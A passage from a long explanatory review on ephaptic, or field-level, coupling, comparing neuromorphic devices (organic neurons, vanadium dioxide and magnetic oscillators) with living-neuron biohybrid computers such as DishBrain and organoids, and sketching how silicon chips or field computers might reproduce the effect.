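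Suppose each device independently receives a pulse with probability p in any short interval, and the oscillation lets pulses through both devices at the same times, for a fraction f of each cycle. Each device then produces an output in a fraction fp of the intervals. If the two devices' outputs were independent, they would coincide in f²p² of the intervals. They actually coincide in fp², because the devices let pulses through at the same times. Coincidences are therefore 1/f times as common as they would be by chance, or ten times as common if f is a tenth.

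Devices can synchronise in this way without interacting or even sharing a liquid. If each device had its own beaker and the experimenters applied the same oscillation to every beaker, the outputs would synchronise just as well. Similarly, four neurons in Anastassiou's slices followed the field from one electrode.

The experiment shows that a common rhythm can temporarily link devices without changing their wiring. Gkoupidenis hopes to use this to connect distant parts of a circuit when a task requires it, but told Advanced Science News (*Brain connections*, 2019) that researchers had "just started exploring global phenomena" in neuromorphic devices.

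### Organic neurons that fire on their own

The devices need to fire to generate a rhythm themselves. In *An organic artificial spiking neuron for in situ neuromorphic sensing and biointerfacing* (2022), Sarkar, Lieberth and colleagues built an artificial neuron from two organic electrochemical transistors, a few resistors and a capacitor. Under a steady voltage, the capacitor repeatedly charges and discharges, producing 6 to 40 spikes a second depending on the capacitor's size.

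This neuron is very sensitive to the voltage of the liquid around its transistors. When the group held it just below its firing threshold, raising the liquid's voltage by a few millivolts made it fire. A slow oscillation in the liquid produced bursts of spikes locked to the oscillation. Right at the threshold, a change of 1 or 2 mV caused irregular firing. The brain's spontaneous extracellular voltages are somewhat smaller, at 0.1 to 1 mV.

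The neuron is much less sensitive once it is firing steadily. An extra 70 mV raised its firing rate by only about 18 per cent, or about 0.26 per cent per millivolt. Two of these neurons disturbing each other by a millivolt could probably stay synchronised only if their natural rates differed by a fraction of a per cent. Organic devices are hard to make that uniform, and Sarkar and colleagues list their variability among the things that need to improve.

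Salt concentration also affects firing. Raising it from 80 to 150 millimoles per litre increased the firing rate from 25 to more than 50 spikes a second, and a rise of 2 per cent could start a silent neuron firing. In a small shared volume, organic neurons might influence one another by absorbing and releasing ions as well as through voltage. An experimenter would have to separate the two effects, as in brain slices.

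These experiments tested only how the liquid affects a single neuron. Sarkar and colleagues mention ephaptic coupling and suggest that a common liquid could let artificial neurons communicate without synapses. There seems to be no published experiment in which several spiking organic neurons do this. A 2025 review, *Multifunctional Organic Materials, Devices, and Mechanisms for Neuroscience, Neuromorphic Computing, and Bioelectronics*, illustrates communication through a common liquid with the 2019 synchronisation experiment and the 25-electrode device, neither of which involved spiking neurons.

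Recent work has connected spiking devices with wires. Prudnikov, Yoon and Kleemann (2026), in *SOMA*, made a neuron circuit entirely from PEDOT:PSS transistors, resistors and capacitors, and connected two of these circuits so that one could inhibit the other. The strength of the inhibition depended on the relative timing of their inputs. Each neuron includes a stage that converts its output into pulses suitable for the next neuron, stops connected neurons from oscillating together, and makes signals travel in one direction only. Prudnikov and colleagues thus deliberately prevented the kind of mutual influence that occurs in ephaptic coupling.

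*Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of unconventional computing materials, describes a spiking neuron that uses ions in extremely narrow, liquid-filled slits. The neuron has a fast channel and a slow channel, modelled on the sodium and potassium channels of an axon. An electronic feedback loop connects the two channels, so even within this single neuron their interaction does not depend on the liquid alone.

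### Vanadium dioxide and heat

Heat can also link devices that share a base. Vanadium dioxide is an insulator at room temperature but conducts like a metal above about 68°C. In a typical oscillator, a capacitor charges until the current through a small piece of vanadium dioxide heats it past this temperature. The capacitor then discharges through the vanadium dioxide, which cools and becomes an insulator again, and the cycle repeats. Each discharge also warms the surrounding material, which brings a neighbouring oscillator closer to switching.

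On a thick base with thermal conductivity k, a steady heat source of power P at the surface raises the temperature at distance r by

ΔT = P / (2πkr)

The equation for the temperature around a small heat source has the same form as the equation for the voltage around a current entering silicon. On sapphire, which has a thermal conductivity of about 35 watts per metre per degree, one milliwatt raises the temperature 10 micrometres away by about half a degree. Heat takes roughly 4 microseconds to diffuse that far and about 400 microseconds to diffuse ten times as far. In this respect, heat is more like potassium spreading between neurons than like an electric field.

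In 2018 Andrei Velichko's group at Petrozavodsk State University in Russia reported that two vanadium-dioxide oscillators could synchronise through heat. The coupling had a range of about 4 to 45 micrometres, depending on the circuit, and worked at up to about 10,000 cycles per second. When the coupling was strong, the oscillators could also lock together at different rates, with one completing several cycles for each cycle of the other.

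Designers can also connect such oscillators electrically. *Monolithically Integrated VO2 Mott Oscillators for Energy-Efficient Spiking Neurons* (2026) reports that two oscillators on one chip synchronised their voltage spikes when a transistor connected them. The transistor acts as an adjustable resistor, so the connection is closer to a gap junction than to a shared medium. Heat could also pass between the oscillators through their shared base, and switching the transistor off would show whether it contributes to the synchrony.

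### Magnetic oscillators and their stray fields

A spin-torque oscillator is a magnetic device, often a few hundred nanometres across, in which an electric current keeps the direction of magnetisation rotating, typically around a billion times a second. The rotating magnetisation produces a stray magnetic field outside the device, which pushes on the magnetisation of nearby oscillators.

The stray field is much like the field of a neuron's dipole. It falls with the cube of the distance, and its effect depends on the orientation of both the source and the responding device. It is also quasi-static, because an electromagnetic wave at a billion cycles per second is about 30 cm long.

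Nicolas Locatelli and colleagues reported in 2015 that the stray field can synchronise a pair of these oscillators, even when their natural frequencies differ noticeably. The coupling strength depended on how the magnetisation was arranged in each device. In 2020 Mohammad Zahedinejad and colleagues synchronised a related type of oscillator in arrays of up to 64. But the oscillators in those arrays shared a continuous magnetic film, which can carry other magnetic interactions between them, so the result does not show what stray fields could do alone.

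Stray fields would act mainly between close neighbours in a large, flat array. An oscillator twice as far away has an eighth of the effect, and there are about twice as many oscillators at that distance, so together they contribute at most about a quarter as much as the nearest ones. A rhythm could still spread across the array, but mostly by passing from neighbour to neighbour.

### Circuits and simulations with "field coupling"

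Some researchers use the term "field coupling" for electronic neurons joined by a capacitor or a pair of coils. A capacitor C between two circuits carries a current

I = C d(V₁ − V₂)/dt

so it responds to changes in the difference between their voltages. With a pair of coils, a changing current in one circuit creates a magnetic field that induces a voltage in the other. Both methods use real fields, but each component connects two chosen circuits, as a synapse or gap junction connects two chosen cells.

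Electronic neurons can synchronise when designers connect them. In *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*, Pinto, Varona and colleagues built two analog circuits that imitate neurons from a lobster's nervous system. When they coupled the circuits in the same ways as the biological cells, the circuits synchronised much as the cells do. This shows that the circuits model the cells well, but it isn't evidence for coupling through a shared medium.

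Much of the work on field coupling consists of simulations. Majhi and Ghosh (2018), in *Alternating chimeras in networks of ephaptically coupled bursting neurons*, arranged model neurons in a ring without synapses and gave each one a variable φ for magnetic flux, which changes as

dφᵢ/dt = −k₁φᵢ + k₂xᵢ + Σⱼ (φⱼ − φᵢ)

Here xᵢ is neuron i's membrane voltage, k₁ and k₂ are constants, and the sum includes every neuron within a chosen range. When the range covered 30 per cent of the ring on each side and the flux acted strongly enough on the voltage, some groups of neurons synchronised while others did not. The synchronised and unsynchronised regions swapped places over time. Majhi and Ghosh compare this to the sleep of dolphins, which rest one brain hemisphere at a time.

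The last term of the equation describes direct links between neurons rather than a field in space. It pulls each neuron's flux towards that of the others, as a resistor between two points pulls their voltages together, and it gives every neuron within range equal weight regardless of distance. The model shows what such links can do, but it is weak evidence about brains, whose magnetic fields are extremely faint.

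*Dynamic effects of electric fields in a hybrid-coupled thermosensitive neuronal network* (Nguessap, Roque and Ferreira, 2025) simulates neurons connected by synapses and gap junctions, not by a field. Each neuron has its own field variable, which depends on its own activity and on an external field. Partly synchronised patterns appear even when the neurons' own fields have no effect. A slowly alternating external field can create or suppress these patterns, so the simulation resembles brain stimulation more than ephaptic coupling.

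### The closest match

The table applies the five tests for field-level coupling to the physical devices. The heat column refers to Velichko's pair of oscillators, and the stray-field column refers to Locatelli's.

| Test | Salt-water array | Heat | Stray magnetic fields | Capacitor or coils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many units generate the influence | In part; the main signal comes from one electrode | Only two so far | Only two so far | No |
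| It spreads without dedicated wires | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| It depends on distance and orientation | On distance, for fast signals | Distance only | Both | Not by design, except between separate coils |
| It acts back on the units that generate it | In part; it changes their currents but not their inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It changes collective behaviour | Only through an imposed rhythm | Yes, the pair synchronises | Yes, the pair synchronises | Yes, the circuits can synchronise |

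Magnetic oscillators come closest to ephaptic coupling on these tests. Their fields depend on distance and orientation much as a neuron's does, and the oscillators synchronise without an outside clock. Their main shortcoming is that the clearest evidence comes from just two oscillators, whereas the ephaptic effects that matter most for theories of the brain involve large populations of neurons.

The salt-water array is closer to the brain in its materials and in how the liquid acts on each device, but its devices do not fire or change their own inputs in response to the liquid. Sarkar's artificial neuron fires, and the current through its transistors helps set the voltage on its capacitor. Several of these neurons in one bath could form the loop that the 2017 array lacks, in which the liquid affects firing and firing affects the liquid, if each spike disturbs the liquid enough to affect the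 other neurons.

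## Living neurons on chips and organoid computing

Living neurons in a dish change the voltage in the fluid around them and respond to it, a feedback loop that artificial neurons in a salt bath still lack. Biohybrid systems, which compute with living neurons connected to electronics, therefore have ephaptic coupling whether or not their designers want it. Its strength depends largely on how the cells are arranged, and the arrangements in most of these systems produce weak fields.

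The neurons often begin as human skin or blood cells, which biologists turn into stem cells and then into neurons. They grow as a flat layer or as an organoid, a ball of tissue up to a few millimetres across with some of the cell types and structure of a brain region. The tissue sits on a multielectrode array, a plate with a few to thousands of tiny electrodes. A computer detects spikes through some electrodes and sends pulses through others. In a closed-loop system, the neurons' activity affects which pulses the computer sends next.

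### DishBrain

The best-known example is DishBrain, which the Melbourne company Cortical Labs built with several universities. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues connected flat cultures of mouse or human neurons to a simple version of the video game Pong (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022).

1. Eight electrodes delivered pulses whose location and rate, between 4 and 40 a second, represented the ball's position.
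2. Activity in one part of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in another part moved it down.
3. When the paddle hit the ball, the electrodes all delivered the same brief burst of pulses. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation.

The design is based on the free energy principle, which holds that living systems act to make their sensory input more predictable. If the theory is right, the neurons should change their activity in ways that avoid misses.

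Both kinds of culture made longer rallies in the last 15 minutes of a session than in the first five. Three controls did not improve: arrays containing only fluid, cultures that received no information about the ball, and a simulation in which random noise moved the paddle. In a second experiment, only cultures that received both kinds of feedback improved over time. Cultures that received the ball's position but no feedback did not.

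These controls make it unlikely that the improvement was an accident of the wiring. But the human cultures started worse than most of the controls, so part of their gain was recovery from a poor start. The second experiment ran for three days, and performance did not improve significantly from one day to the next. Adapting within 20 minutes shows that a culture changed its behaviour, but without further gains the next day, it is weaker evidence of lasting memory.

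Most of the criticism concerned the word "sentience" in the title. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), thirty scientists objected to the claim that a layer of neurons had displayed intelligent and sentient behaviour. The DishBrain group replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023) that it had used the word in a technical sense, meaning responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. The cultures may well be sentient in that sense, but most readers take the word to mean feeling, which the experiment did not test. A neuroscientist quoted by the Science Media Centre called the results "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses". Brett Kagan, Cortical Labs' chief scientific officer, told Scientific American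 that the neurons show no signs of consciousness.

### The CL1

Cortical Labs now sells a commercial successor, the CL1, for $35,000, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026). Customers can also run programs on the company's neurons over the internet. In August 2026 a rack of 20 units began operating in Singapore. Each unit uses about 25 watts, according to a Cortical Labs figure reported in Stan (2026), *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*. That is low for a computer, but a whole human brain, which has far more neurons, uses only about 20 watts.

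In a demonstration from early 2026, 200,000 neurons played the shooting game Doom. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that they played clumsily and their character died often. It is hard to tell how much the neurons contributed. R&D World explains that ordinary computers translated the game into pulses, generated the rewards and ran the program that learned from them. The developer had to keep the translation program from beating the game on its own. A decoder in the software turns spikes into moves, and the software can replace the decoder's output with zeros or random values so that other people can check what the neurons add.

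*Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cortical Labs and Honda, provides better evidence of learning. Cultures steered through a simulated grid by following something like a scent trail. The group tried about 1,300 stimulation setups over 4,000 hours and found 12 with which the cultures learned consistently. With these setups, the cultures did better than deep Q-networks, programs that learn by trial and error, when both had the same number of attempts.

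A search this large can turn up successes by luck. If each setting had a 1 per cent chance of passing without any learning, about 13 of the 1,300 would pass. The 12 settings are therefore convincing only to the extent that they keep working, ideally in fresh cultures. Limiting the number of attempts also favours the neurons over a program, which can usually make millions of attempts easily.

Two further Cortical Labs projects appeared in October 2026. *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (Nield, 2026) describes how the company used its neurons to control a robot dog. *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the company also linked 15 CL1 units, which improved their performance on learning tasks. Each unit has its own fluid, so one culture's field cannot reach another. The units can affect one another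 only through electronics, much as distant neurons on a neuromorphic chip do.

### Brainoware and FinalSpark

Brainoware, which Feng Guo's group at Indiana University described in 2023, uses a brain organoid as a reservoir. In reservoir computing, an input disturbs a complicated system, and a simple program learns to interpret the resulting activity. Only the program needs training. Guo's group converted 240 recordings of eight men speaking Japanese vowels into pulses and had the program identify the speaker from the organoid's response. Accuracy rose from about 51 to 78 per cent over two days, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing.

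The group also gave some organoids a drug that blocks changes in synapses, and their accuracy did not rise in the same way. This suggests that the organoid itself changed and that the improvement did not come from the program alone. But a reservoir can perform well without being intelligent. In 2003 two researchers used ripples in a tank of water as a reservoir and taught a program to tell the spoken words "zero" and "one" apart. Brainoware was a laboratory demonstration, and there seems to be no commercial version as of 2026.

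FinalSpark, a Swiss company, rents out organoids that researchers can stimulate and record over the internet. In 2024 it described a system of 16 organoids, each about half a millimetre wide with eight electrodes, which typically survived around 100 days. The system can also reward an organoid with light that releases dopamine, a chemical involved in learning. FinalSpark mainly provides a platform for other people's experiments, so there is less to say about what its organoids have learned.

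In one of those experiments, University of Bristol researchers converted signals from a touch sensor into pulses and used organoids to classify Braille characters. *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* (McRae, 2026) reports an accuracy of up to 83 per cent when the group combined several organoids. The organoids received no feedback, so this is another example of a computer learning to interpret living tissue rather than the tissue learning to read. *Brain Organoid Computing* (Talavera and Ulmann, 2025) lists short lifespans and poor reproducibility among the field's main challenges. Both make learning hard to study, and poor reproducibility means that a result from one organoid may not hold for the next.

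### Why cultures make weak fields

Cultured neurons often fire together. Kagan and colleagues saw synchronised bursts in their mouse cultures after two weeks and in one type of human culture after about ten weeks. Synchrony helps produce a strong field, but the cells also need to point the same way. In a flat culture, the dendrites spread sideways in all directions, so the currents of neighbouring cells largely cancel even when the cells fire together.

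If 10,000 aligned, synchronised neurons produced a field of 1 V/m, the same neurons pointing in random directions would typically produce about 0.01 V/m. This weaker field would shift the voltage at the soma by 0.002 mV, about a hundredth of a cortical cell's own noise.

The fluid makes less difference. Culture medium conducts nearly four times as well as grey matter, which lowers the voltages, but the insulating plate under the cells doubles them, as the surface of a silicon chip does. In medium with a conductivity σ of 1.5 siemens per metre, one nanoampere therefore produces about 1 microvolt at a tenth of a millimetre, half the figure for cortex.

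Organoids are three-dimensional and partly ordered. In many of them, young cells line up around small cavities like the spokes of a wheel. If such cells formed a perfect sphere, with their current sinks on the inside and their sources on the outside, the currents would flow only within the shell and the voltage outside would be zero. Real organoids are less regular, so some of the field leaks out, but a weak signal at a surface electrode does not prove that the cells inside are exposed to only a weak field.

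Closely spaced neurons can still be coupled when the large-scale field is weak, as Purkinje cells in the cerebellum are. Cultured axons often grow in bundles, with narrow gaps between them.

The strongest fields in these systems come from the electrodes. A pulse of 15 microamperes from an electrode on the plate produces, at distance r, a field of

E = I / (2πσr²)

The field is about 160 V/m at a tenth of a millimetre from the electrode and 1.6 V/m at one millimetre. The first is strong enough to fire a neuron if it lasts long enough for the membrane to charge, and the second is similar in strength to the field of a natural brain rhythm, although such pulses often last only a fraction of a millisecond. An electrode acts on neurons through the same physics as ephaptic coupling, by changing the voltage outside the cell. In DishBrain, the neurons also influence the fields that later act on them,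 because their activity moves the paddle in a game of Pong. But a computer chooses those fields according to the game's rules and applies them through dedicated wires.

### Brain waves in organoids

Some organoids produce rhythmic electrical activity. According to *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid*, work from Alysson Muotri's laboratory in California showed that this activity can resemble an EEG. The best-known of these experiments, from 2019, followed cortical organoids for about ten months. Their activity developed from scattered spikes into regular bursts two or three times a second, with faster rhythms inside the bursts.

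The group then trained a program to estimate the age of premature babies from EEG features such as how often bursts occurred and how far apart they were. When the group applied the program to organoids more than about 25 weeks old, its estimates rose with the organoids' real age. News reports compared the organoids to the brains of premature babies.

That comparison goes well beyond the evidence. A scalp electrode picks up activity from a wide area of cortex, whereas the organoids were a few millimetres wide and sat directly on the electrodes. The program used only a limited set of features that both recordings share. An organoid could match a baby's burst timing without having the baby's sensory input, connections to other brain regions or layered cortex. Even flat cultures burst in synchrony, so young networks of neurons may generally tend to burst.

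In 2021 another group fused two kinds of organoid so that the tissue contained both excitatory and inhibitory cells, and recorded a wider range of rhythms than earlier experiments had, including gamma. Similar organoids made from the cells of people with Rett syndrome, a developmental disorder that often causes seizures, showed abnormally synchronised activity. This is good evidence that the rhythms depend on the balance of cells and are not just noise. In 2022 a third group found that some neurons in organoids fire at a particular phase of a theta rhythm.

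None of this shows that the field synchronizes the cells, since synapses could do so, as in a living brain. But organoids are easier to experiment on than brains, because blocking their synapses doesn't harm an animal.

### Four neurons in a channel

In *Reproducible Human Neural Circuits Printed with Single-Cell Precision*, Striebel, Habibey and colleagues (2025) at the University of Bonn built very small circuits in which axons had to run side by side. They used a fine glass pipette to place human neurons one at a time into tiny wells above an array of 60 electrodes. Placing 16 neurons took about 20 minutes. Each circuit for the ephaptic experiments had up to four neurons. Their axons grew through separate channels, then met in a curved chamber that guided them into one shared channel, 30 micrometres wide and 5 micrometres high.

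The group compared circuits with different numbers of surviving neurons, and also blocked excitatory synapses and gap junctions with drugs.

| Measurement | Effect of more neurons | Result with connections blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of spikes | Slower | Blocking synapses or gap junctions made no significant difference |
| Synchrony of spikes | Higher | Not reported |
| Rate of bursts | Higher | Still rose with the number of neurons |
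| Firing during electrical stimulation | Rose more than in proportion | Still rose with excitatory synapses blocked |

The speeds came from 60 spikes in single-neuron circuits, 100 in circuits of two to four neurons and 79 in channels filled with larger populations. Spikes also travelled more slowly where axons ran together than where they ran apart. Axons often thin with distance from the cell body, which could also slow spikes, but changes in speed over time are harder to explain by thinning. In one circuit, the spikes slowed as the axons gathered into a bundle and sped up again after two of the four neurons died.

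The stimulation result is less direct. Models predict that ephaptic coupling lowers the stimulus needed to make neurons fire. The group applied pulses of 15 microamperes and inferred a lower threshold from the higher firing rates, but did not vary the current to measure the threshold itself. With synapses blocked, this comparison used only 4 to 10 electrodes for each circuit size. The burst rates are also hard to interpret, because four neurons would probably produce more bursts than two even if they did not interact.

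Ions building up in the channel could also slow spikes. Striebel and colleagues consider this unlikely because the neurons fired fewer than six times a second on average and the axons filled only about 2 per cent of the channel, which left plenty of fluid to dilute the ions.

But a roomy channel should also make ephaptic coupling weak. In cable theory, when identical axons carry spikes side by side in step, the speed is

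v = v₀ / √(1 + κ)

where v₀ is the speed when the fluid has no resistance and κ is Goldwyn and Rinzel's coupling number. If the axons fill 2 per cent of the cross-section and the fluid has the same resistivity as the inside of the cells, κ is about 0.02 and the spikes slow by only 1 per cent. To slow them by 20 per cent, κ would have to be about 0.56, which means the axons would have to fill 36 per cent of the space through which the current returns.

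A change of 1 per cent would be very hard to detect in 100 spikes, so the real slowing was probably larger than this estimate. The axons may have pressed tightly together, with supporting cells or other material keeping current from spreading into the rest of the channel. Measuring the voltage between the axons would help settle the question.

The way the group measured speed adds some uncertainty. Its software could not reliably match spikes to neurons, so the group timed the first clear rise in voltage at each electrode. The calculated speed would be wrong if one axon's spike arrived first at one electrode and another axon's spike arrived first at the next.

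The University of Bonn's press release, *New method developed for the precise production of human neural circuits* (2025), calls the results the first direct experimental evidence of ephaptic coupling in a controlled human neural circuit. The evidence is fairly good, because several measurements changed in the predicted direction and the main ones did not depend on synapses. "Direct" is too strong, since the group changed the number and spacing of the axons, not the field itself. Striebel and colleagues suggest adding cells that wrap axons in insulating myelin, which would weaken the coupling without changing the neurons.

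The results also concern axons that run close together or touch, as in Arvanitaki's experiments, and provide little evidence about fields that span a whole culture.

### Has a biohybrid computer used its fields?

There seems to be no published evidence that any biohybrid computer uses ephaptic coupling to compute. Striebel's circuits showed measurable signs of ephaptic coupling but performed no task. Striebel's doctoral thesis, *Engineering Human Neural Circuits with Single-Cell Precision* (2026), describes a separate attempt to teach ordinary cultures to classify patterns by stimulating them repeatedly. The cultures' activity became more coherent, but they showed no signs of learning.

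Fields may have played a part in DishBrain or Brainoware, since the neurons in both produce them. But the experiments varied the feedback or blocked changes in synapses, and did not alter the fields between cells. Synapses are enough to explain the results. Here is how the systems compare on the five tests for field-level coupling.

| Test | Flat culture | Organoid | Striebel's circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
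| Many units generate the influence | Yes, but most of it cancels | Yes, but much of it cancels | Only up to four neurons |
| It spreads without dedicated wires | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It depends on distance and orientation | Yes | Yes | On distance; the channel fixes the orientation |
| It acts back on the units that generate it | Yes, but probably weakly | Yes, with unknown strength | Yes |
| It changes collective behaviour | Unknown | Unknown | Probably |

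The first four answers for cultures and organoids follow from the physics, as they do for brain tissue, so the missing evidence is for the fifth test.

### Could an organoid have experiences?

Godfrey-Smith thinks artificial systems would need new hardware to have experiences, but he calls organoids "a different matter". Organoids are made of neurons, so they don't have to imitate a nervous system's physical activity. They have synapses, ions moving across membranes and, in some cases, rhythms that span much of the tissue. He thinks organoids may raise practical ethical problems quite soon, and that hybrids of living and artificial parts may too, once they have enough neurons.

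An organoid alone in a dish, like a slice of cortex, lacks a point of view, which is the other half of what Godfrey-Smith's account requires. A biohybrid system supplies part of a point of view. DishBrain's neurons received signals about a ball and moved a paddle, and the CL1's neurons have steered a robot. Connecting an organoid with strong rhythms to a similar loop of sensing and action would combine both parts of the account in one system.

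We can't conclude much from the number of neurons alone about whether a culture has experiences. The culture that played Doom had 200,000 neurons, about as many as Godfrey-Smith gives for a fly's brain. But a fly's neurons form specialised circuits for seeing, moving and sleeping, while cultured neurons connect largely at random. If experience comes in degrees, as Godfrey-Smith expects, there may be no definite answer to whether a simple culture has it.

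The arrangement of the cells matters more in field theories. Suppose two organoids have the same number of neurons and fire in the same patterns, but only one has its neurons aligned. The aligned organoid's field could be many times stronger. A functionalist would expect no difference in experience between the two unless the field changed what the neurons did.

McFadden's theory requires a field that carries complex information and influences actions. A disordered culture's field is probably too weak for that, and the culture's synchronised bursts carry little information. Pockett's theory requires only that the field have the right pattern, and an organoid's field might have it even if the field affected no neurons. In Hunt and Schooler's theory, shared resonance creates a larger conscious whole, so an organoid with a steady rhythm would be a good candidate for some very simple experience.

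The free energy principle guided DishBrain's design. Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) argue in *Playing Brains* that if one accepts the designers' assumptions about the brain, the system might risk creating artificial suffering, and they call for caution. The training depends on stimulation that the neurons supposedly act to avoid. Avoidance does not have to involve feeling, since a thermostat also acts to correct a temperature, but human neurons are a more plausible basis for suffering. Researchers who wanted to reduce the risk could test gentler feedback. When Kagan and colleagues replaced the unpredictable pulses with silence, the cultures still made longer rallies than cultures with no feedback, although they did not improve significantly during a session.

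## What a machine with ephaptic coupling would take

Living neurons already have ephaptic coupling, but a designer who wants it in silicon has to add it. Reproducing the electric field's effect on neurons is easier than producing a field that has the same effect.

### A grid that stands for the fluid

The resistive grids on existing chips mostly imitate connections between cells. A designer could add a second grid to represent the fluid outside the cells. Each silicon neuron would feed a copy of its membrane current into this second grid, and a small circuit would subtract the grid's local voltage from the neuron's own. No published silicon chip seems to do this, so the design is only a sketch.

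The designer has to choose which current to copy. In a silicon neuron with a single capacitor, the synaptic, leak and charging currents add up to zero, so a copy of their total would contribute nothing. The neuron therefore needs at least two compartments, a "dendrite" and a "soma", joined by a resistance Ra. Excitatory input to the dendrite drives a current J through Ra to the soma. In a real cell, the same current would leave through the soma's membrane and return to the dendrite through the fluid outside the cell, so J is the current to copy.

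If all the neurons stand upright side by side, like pyramidal cells, the grid needs only one node per neuron. The node's voltage D represents how much more positive the fluid is beside the soma than beside the dendrite. At each node,

J + Σ (Dneighbour − D)/R = G D

Here R is the resistance between neighbouring nodes. G is the conductance from a node to a fixed reference, and it represents the path straight back through the fluid from soma to dendrite. If Vs is the voltage inside the soma, the circuit sets the soma's membrane voltage to

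Vm = Vs − D/2

and raises the dendrite's membrane voltage by D/2. The factor of a half comes from cable theory, in which the ends of a short neuron shift by half the voltage difference in the fluid.

To imitate a theta-sized field, the grid should shift the soma by 1.5 to 3 per cent of the distance from rest to threshold. On the 32-neuron chip whose threshold is 170 mV above rest, that is about 2.6 to 5.1 mV. If 1/G is 100 megohms, every neuron in a large synchronised group would have to feed in about 50 to 100 picoamperes. With a decay length of 10 nodes, one neuron acting alone would produce less than a hundredth of the group's voltage, even at its own node, so only a population would have much effect, as in the brain.

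A switch could reverse both of a neuron's connections to the grid, in effect turning the neuron upside down. This would give the chip a simple form of orientation, which ordinary resistive grids lack.

### Cost, stability and tuning

The extra circuits might need about a dozen transistors per neuron. For a million neurons, the copied currents would use only about 0.2 milliwatts at 1.8 V, though the circuits that subtract the grid's voltage would use more. The second compartment could be the larger addition, because many silicon neurons have only one.

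With the natural sign, the grid opposes the current that feeds it. When all the neurons receive the same input, the current in each is

J = x / (Ra + 1/G)

where x is the difference between the membrane voltages of the dendrite and the soma. The grid acts like an extra resistance, so it can't make the current run away. The ratio of 1/G to Ra is this circuit's version of Goldwyn and Rinzel's coupling number κ. If a designer accidentally reversed the sign, the denominator would become Ra − 1/G, and the neurons would drive one another to the limits of the circuit once κ reached 1. Fluid can't do this because it has no power supply.

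Delays could also cause problems. If each node has a capacitance of 50 femtofarads, the grid takes about 5 microseconds to settle. This delay would not affect a neuron that responds over 10 milliseconds. On a chip that runs 1,000 times faster than the brain, the same neuron would respond in 10 microseconds, and the late feedback might create oscillations of its own. Lower resistances would speed up the grid but require more current.

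Tuning is probably the hardest part. On the 32-neuron chip, a neuron's voltage climbs 235 mV from reset to threshold, so a shift of 5.1 mV moves a spike by only about 2 per cent of a cycle. Firing rates on the ROLLS chip varied several times more than that, too much for the shift to correct. Victoria Filée's master's thesis at the University of Liège describes a similar problem with ultra-low-power analog neurons. Each neuron needed its own calibration, which is impractical on a large scale, but at higher power the neurons were alike enough to share one.

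Coupling strength also has a useful range. *A minimal reaction-diffusion neural model generates C. elegans undulation* (2021) describes a chain of analog neurons, modelled on a worm's nervous system and connected by resistors of about 1 to 3 megohms. Larger resistors delayed the next neuron's spike, and when the resistance was too high, the current was too small to trigger one. The sign of the coupling matters too. When Pinto and colleagues connected one of their electronic neurons to a living lobster neuron, positive coupling made the two burst together, and strong negative coupling made them burst alternately.

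A working chip would allow an experiment that is very hard to do in a brain. The experimenter could switch off the fluid grid, leave every synapse as it was, and see whether the neurons' synchrony or task performance changed.

### The effect without the field

The fluid grid would carry real voltages from node to node, not stored numbers. But the neurons would respond only because a circuit measured each voltage and subtracted it. A designer could move the grid to a separate chip and connect it by wires, and the neurons would fire as before, apart from small delays. In tissue, moving the fluid away from the neurons would end the coupling.

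### McFadden's hybrid computer

McFadden wants a machine with a real electromagnetic field. *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits* outlines a three-layer design that he calls "very sketchy".

1. The logic layer runs ordinary programs and neural networks on digital hardware. Its activity also generates electromagnetic fields.
2. In the field layer, these fields reinforce or cancel one another, and the resulting pattern serves as an analog computation. Possible parts include resonators, waveguides and antennas inside the logic circuits.
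3. The interaction layer detects the pattern and uses it to change what the logic gates do. Possible parts include field-sensitive transistors and magnetic components.

The layers correspond to the three stages of the loop in McFadden's theory of the brain. The paper gives no field strengths, frequencies, or worked example of a problem the machine would solve. McFadden acknowledges that outside signals could disrupt the field, that engineers would have to develop the field-sensitive gates, and that there is no established way to train such a machine.

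The second layer may not resemble the brain's field. For waves to interfere across a chip 1 cm wide, their wavelength can't be much longer than the chip. In silicon, that means frequencies of about 9 billion cycles per second or more. The brain's field is near-static and has no such waves. Even if McFadden is right about the brain, a wave computer might not have the same kind of consciousness, or any.

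The third layer has a different problem. Digital gates are reliable because small disturbances don't change their output. A gate that responds to a weak field loses some of that protection, so it will also respond to noise. The layer is necessary because classical fields only add, and something else has to apply a threshold.

McFadden also hopes that fields would save energy. He contrasts the brain's 20 watts with the 28 million watts of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The brain's field is certainly cheap. A field of 1 V/m throughout a 1.3-litre brain would dissipate

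σE² × volume = 0.4 × 1² × 0.0013 ≈ 0.0005 watts

That shows only that the field costs little, not that it does much of the brain's computing.

### Thompson's evolved circuit

McFadden's main evidence that electronics can exploit stray fields is an experiment from the University of Sussex. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells customers can reconnect with software. ("Field" here means outside the factory, not an electromagnetic field.) A program generated random circuits, tested each one on the real chip, and bred new circuits from the best, with random changes.

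The task was to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000, using at most 100 logic cells. After thousands of generations the program produced a circuit that could do it, and Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) notes that it had no clock or external components. This is impressive because a logic cell responds in nanoseconds, while a cycle of even the faster tone lasts 100,000 nanoseconds.

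Some of the cells had no chain of connections leading to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a constant value. He suggested that they might affect nearby cells through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. McFadden leaves out the power-supply wiring and writes that the team thought the circuit had probably used electromagnetic coupling. Nobody seems to have settled the question. One test would be to hold the supply voltage steady beside the unconnected cells. If fixing those cells' values then no longer made the circuit work less well, they had probably acted through the supply.

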